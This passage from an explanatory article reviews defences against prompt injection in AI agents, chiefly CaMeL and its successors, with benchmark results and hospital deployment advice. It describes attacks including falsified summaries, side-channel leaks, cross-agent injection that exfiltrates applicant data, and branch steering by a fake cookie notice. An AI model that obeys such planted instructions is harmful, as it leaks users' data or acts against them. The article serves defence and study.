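The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections planted in the material. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's results with OpenAI's o3. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent overall, and roughly three times as many per completed task.

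That is a reasonable price for an agent that handles confidential files, but several problems remain.

First, the summary can still be false. The hidden passage could make the reader write that Ferry's April update deletes files, and Sam would receive this in an email from a trusted colleague. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this. The software could at least label the email as a summary of a public forum page, so Sam knows how much to trust it.

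Some tasks also can't be planned without reading the text. If the technician asks the agent to follow the installation steps on the vendor's website, the planner can't list those steps in advance. The technician would have to approve each one, which brings back the problem of tired users. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest unsolved problem for this kind of defence.

An agent's pattern of actions can also leak information. Suppose a plan opens a page on the poster's website only if the server list shows an old version of Ferry. The agent sends no private data, but the poster can learn from the visit that the hospital hasn't installed the patch. CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two leaks through such side channels.

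Finally, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that any system requiring users to think about security policies makes him nervous. The labels also have to be right. If the technician copies the forum post into the request, CaMeL treats the stranger's words as the technician's own.

### What CaMeL's successors add

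Many companies now divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands a task to another. Suppose the technician's agent sends a separate email agent the message "Send this to Sam", followed by the summary. The email agent's planner treats the whole message as a request from its user, including any command that came from the page. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using three agents that each ran CaMeL. A hostile entry in a database of job applicants made the last agent send the applicants' details to an outside address.

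The multi-CaMeL defense splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planner sees the instruction, while the outside text travels separately as a value the planner can't read. Multi-CaMeL was tested with 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
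| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test used a fixed set of attacks, so it reveals little about newer models. GPT-5.5, in the last row, resisted all of them without any help, so the test can't measure what CaMeL adds for that model. The reason to use CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would be to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

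That protection reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The experiments included no rules on where data may flow, and strict rules would probably block some more tasks.

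Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. With leading models, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of an ordinary one.

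A hostile page can also influence which branch such an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advert disguised as one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. The attacker is limited to actions already in the plan, but a plan with 40 branches gives them many to choose from.

Two other successors make the guarantees more precise. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines the whole plan before the agent does anything. The hospital could require that no plan disconnects a server without an approval step, and the checker would report any path through the plan that breaks this rule so the planner can repair it. The checker simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a small formal language that can describe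 designs like CaMeL and a proof of a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing an input can't affect any output that the labels protect from it. The proof applies to the formal language, so a programming mistake in a real product could still break the protection.

#### Would they survive an adaptive attacker?

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed tests, on which the earlier defences also looked strong. Narisetty and colleagues, who build such security tools themselves, argue that it is too early to be confident in these designs. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action an agent takes against a list of permitted ones. Progent uses a language model to write that list, so they wrote an attack meant to make the model permit a harmful action.

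Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the agent used a weak 7-billion-parameter model, and the attack may have been a bad one. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

CaMeL's design is a better reason to expect it to hold up than this one experiment. An adaptive attacker improves a text by seeing how the model reacts, but CaMeL's planner never sees the text. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the interpreter or the rules, use a side channel, or do harm within the existing plan. The interpreter and the rules can contain mistakes, but those are ordinary flaws that somebody can patch.

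### Will the problem ever be solved?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. David C, writing for the UK's NCSC the same month, thought it may never be completely preventable. Debenedetti's team, however, claims that CaMeL offers strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere made a similar case for a wider set of designs. The researchers deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which they consider a good trade for security.

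The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest, since both accept that the model itself remains easy to mislead. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and cites Debenedetti's work as an early example. Debenedetti's team says in its paper that prompt injection is still not solved.

They differ on how much useful work an agent can do under a restrictive design. OpenAI was writing about an agent that can visit any website and use the user's accounts there, which is close to the hardest case. CaMeL does best when an agent has a few well-defined tools and the user can say in advance what should happen. The results so far fit this difference, since CaMeL kept about 92% of the undefended agent's performance on AgentDojo and at most 57% on screen tasks.

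So for a task like emailing a summary to Sam, a company can realistically guarantee only where the email goes and what else the agent may do. For an agent with free use of a browser, a company can make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage. Neither approach can guarantee that the summary is true.

### What an organisation should decide

An organisation that deploys a chatbot should first ask what would happen if a stranger controlled it for an hour. If the outcome would be unacceptable under any restrictions, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model. Otherwise, the organisation has to choose what the chatbot may read, know and do. The hospital might make the following choices for the technician's assistant.

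| Question | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| What may it read? | The vendor's website and official advisories by default, and other pages only in sessions without hospital data |
| What may it know? | Server names and software versions, but no passwords or patient records |
| What may it do alone? | Write answers and draft emails to IT staff |
| What needs approval? | Sending anything outside the hospital, installing software or changing a setting |
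| What may it never do? | Create accounts, change its own permissions or switch off logging |

The systems the chatbot uses should enforce these decisions. If its account lacks permission to install software, the installation fails even if the model obeys a hostile page, whereas an instruction not to install software is only more text for the model to read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control close to the thing it protects, so the payment system enforces the payment limit and the network blocks unapproved destinations.

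Permissions also change after launch. A connection to another program that can only read data today may gain the ability to delete it in an update. Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as one that reads the server list and one that opens web addresses. The hospital should keep a list of its agents and their tools, name somebody responsible for each, and repeat the review whenever a tool changes.

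#### What to log

OpenAI advises recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent did the work, what it tried to do and where, who approved it, and what changed as a result. Failed actions belong in the log too, because an attacker usually needs several attempts to get the wording right, and a run of blocked requests may be the first sign of an attack.

David C suggests that the log may need to include everything the model reads and writes, whereas OpenAI wants organisations to keep sensitive content to a minimum. These aims conflict for a hospital, because a complete log could become another store of private data. The hospital could keep outside pages in full and remove personal details from the rest of the log. It should save each page as the model received it, since some hostile websites, like Ayush Paul's, show their text only to AI visitors.

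#### How fast to withdraw access

Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate steps. When an agent logs in to another system, it often receives a token, a temporary digital pass. Ending the agent's task may leave the token valid, and cancelling the token may not stop a task already running.

Suppose the staff notice an attack after 20 minutes and need five more to shut down the agent. If the agent's passes last an hour and nobody can cancel them early, an attacker who has copied one may have up to 85 minutes of access. If passes last ten minutes, the limit falls to 35 minutes. Shorter passes add almost no work for the hospital, because software renews them automatically.

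The agent also needs its own account. If it works through the technician's account, the hospital can't shut it out without shutting out the technician, and the log won't show which of them sent an email. Before the staff let the agent act alone, they should practise the whole procedure with a harmless planted instruction and time how long they take to notice the attack, stop the agent and cancel its passes.
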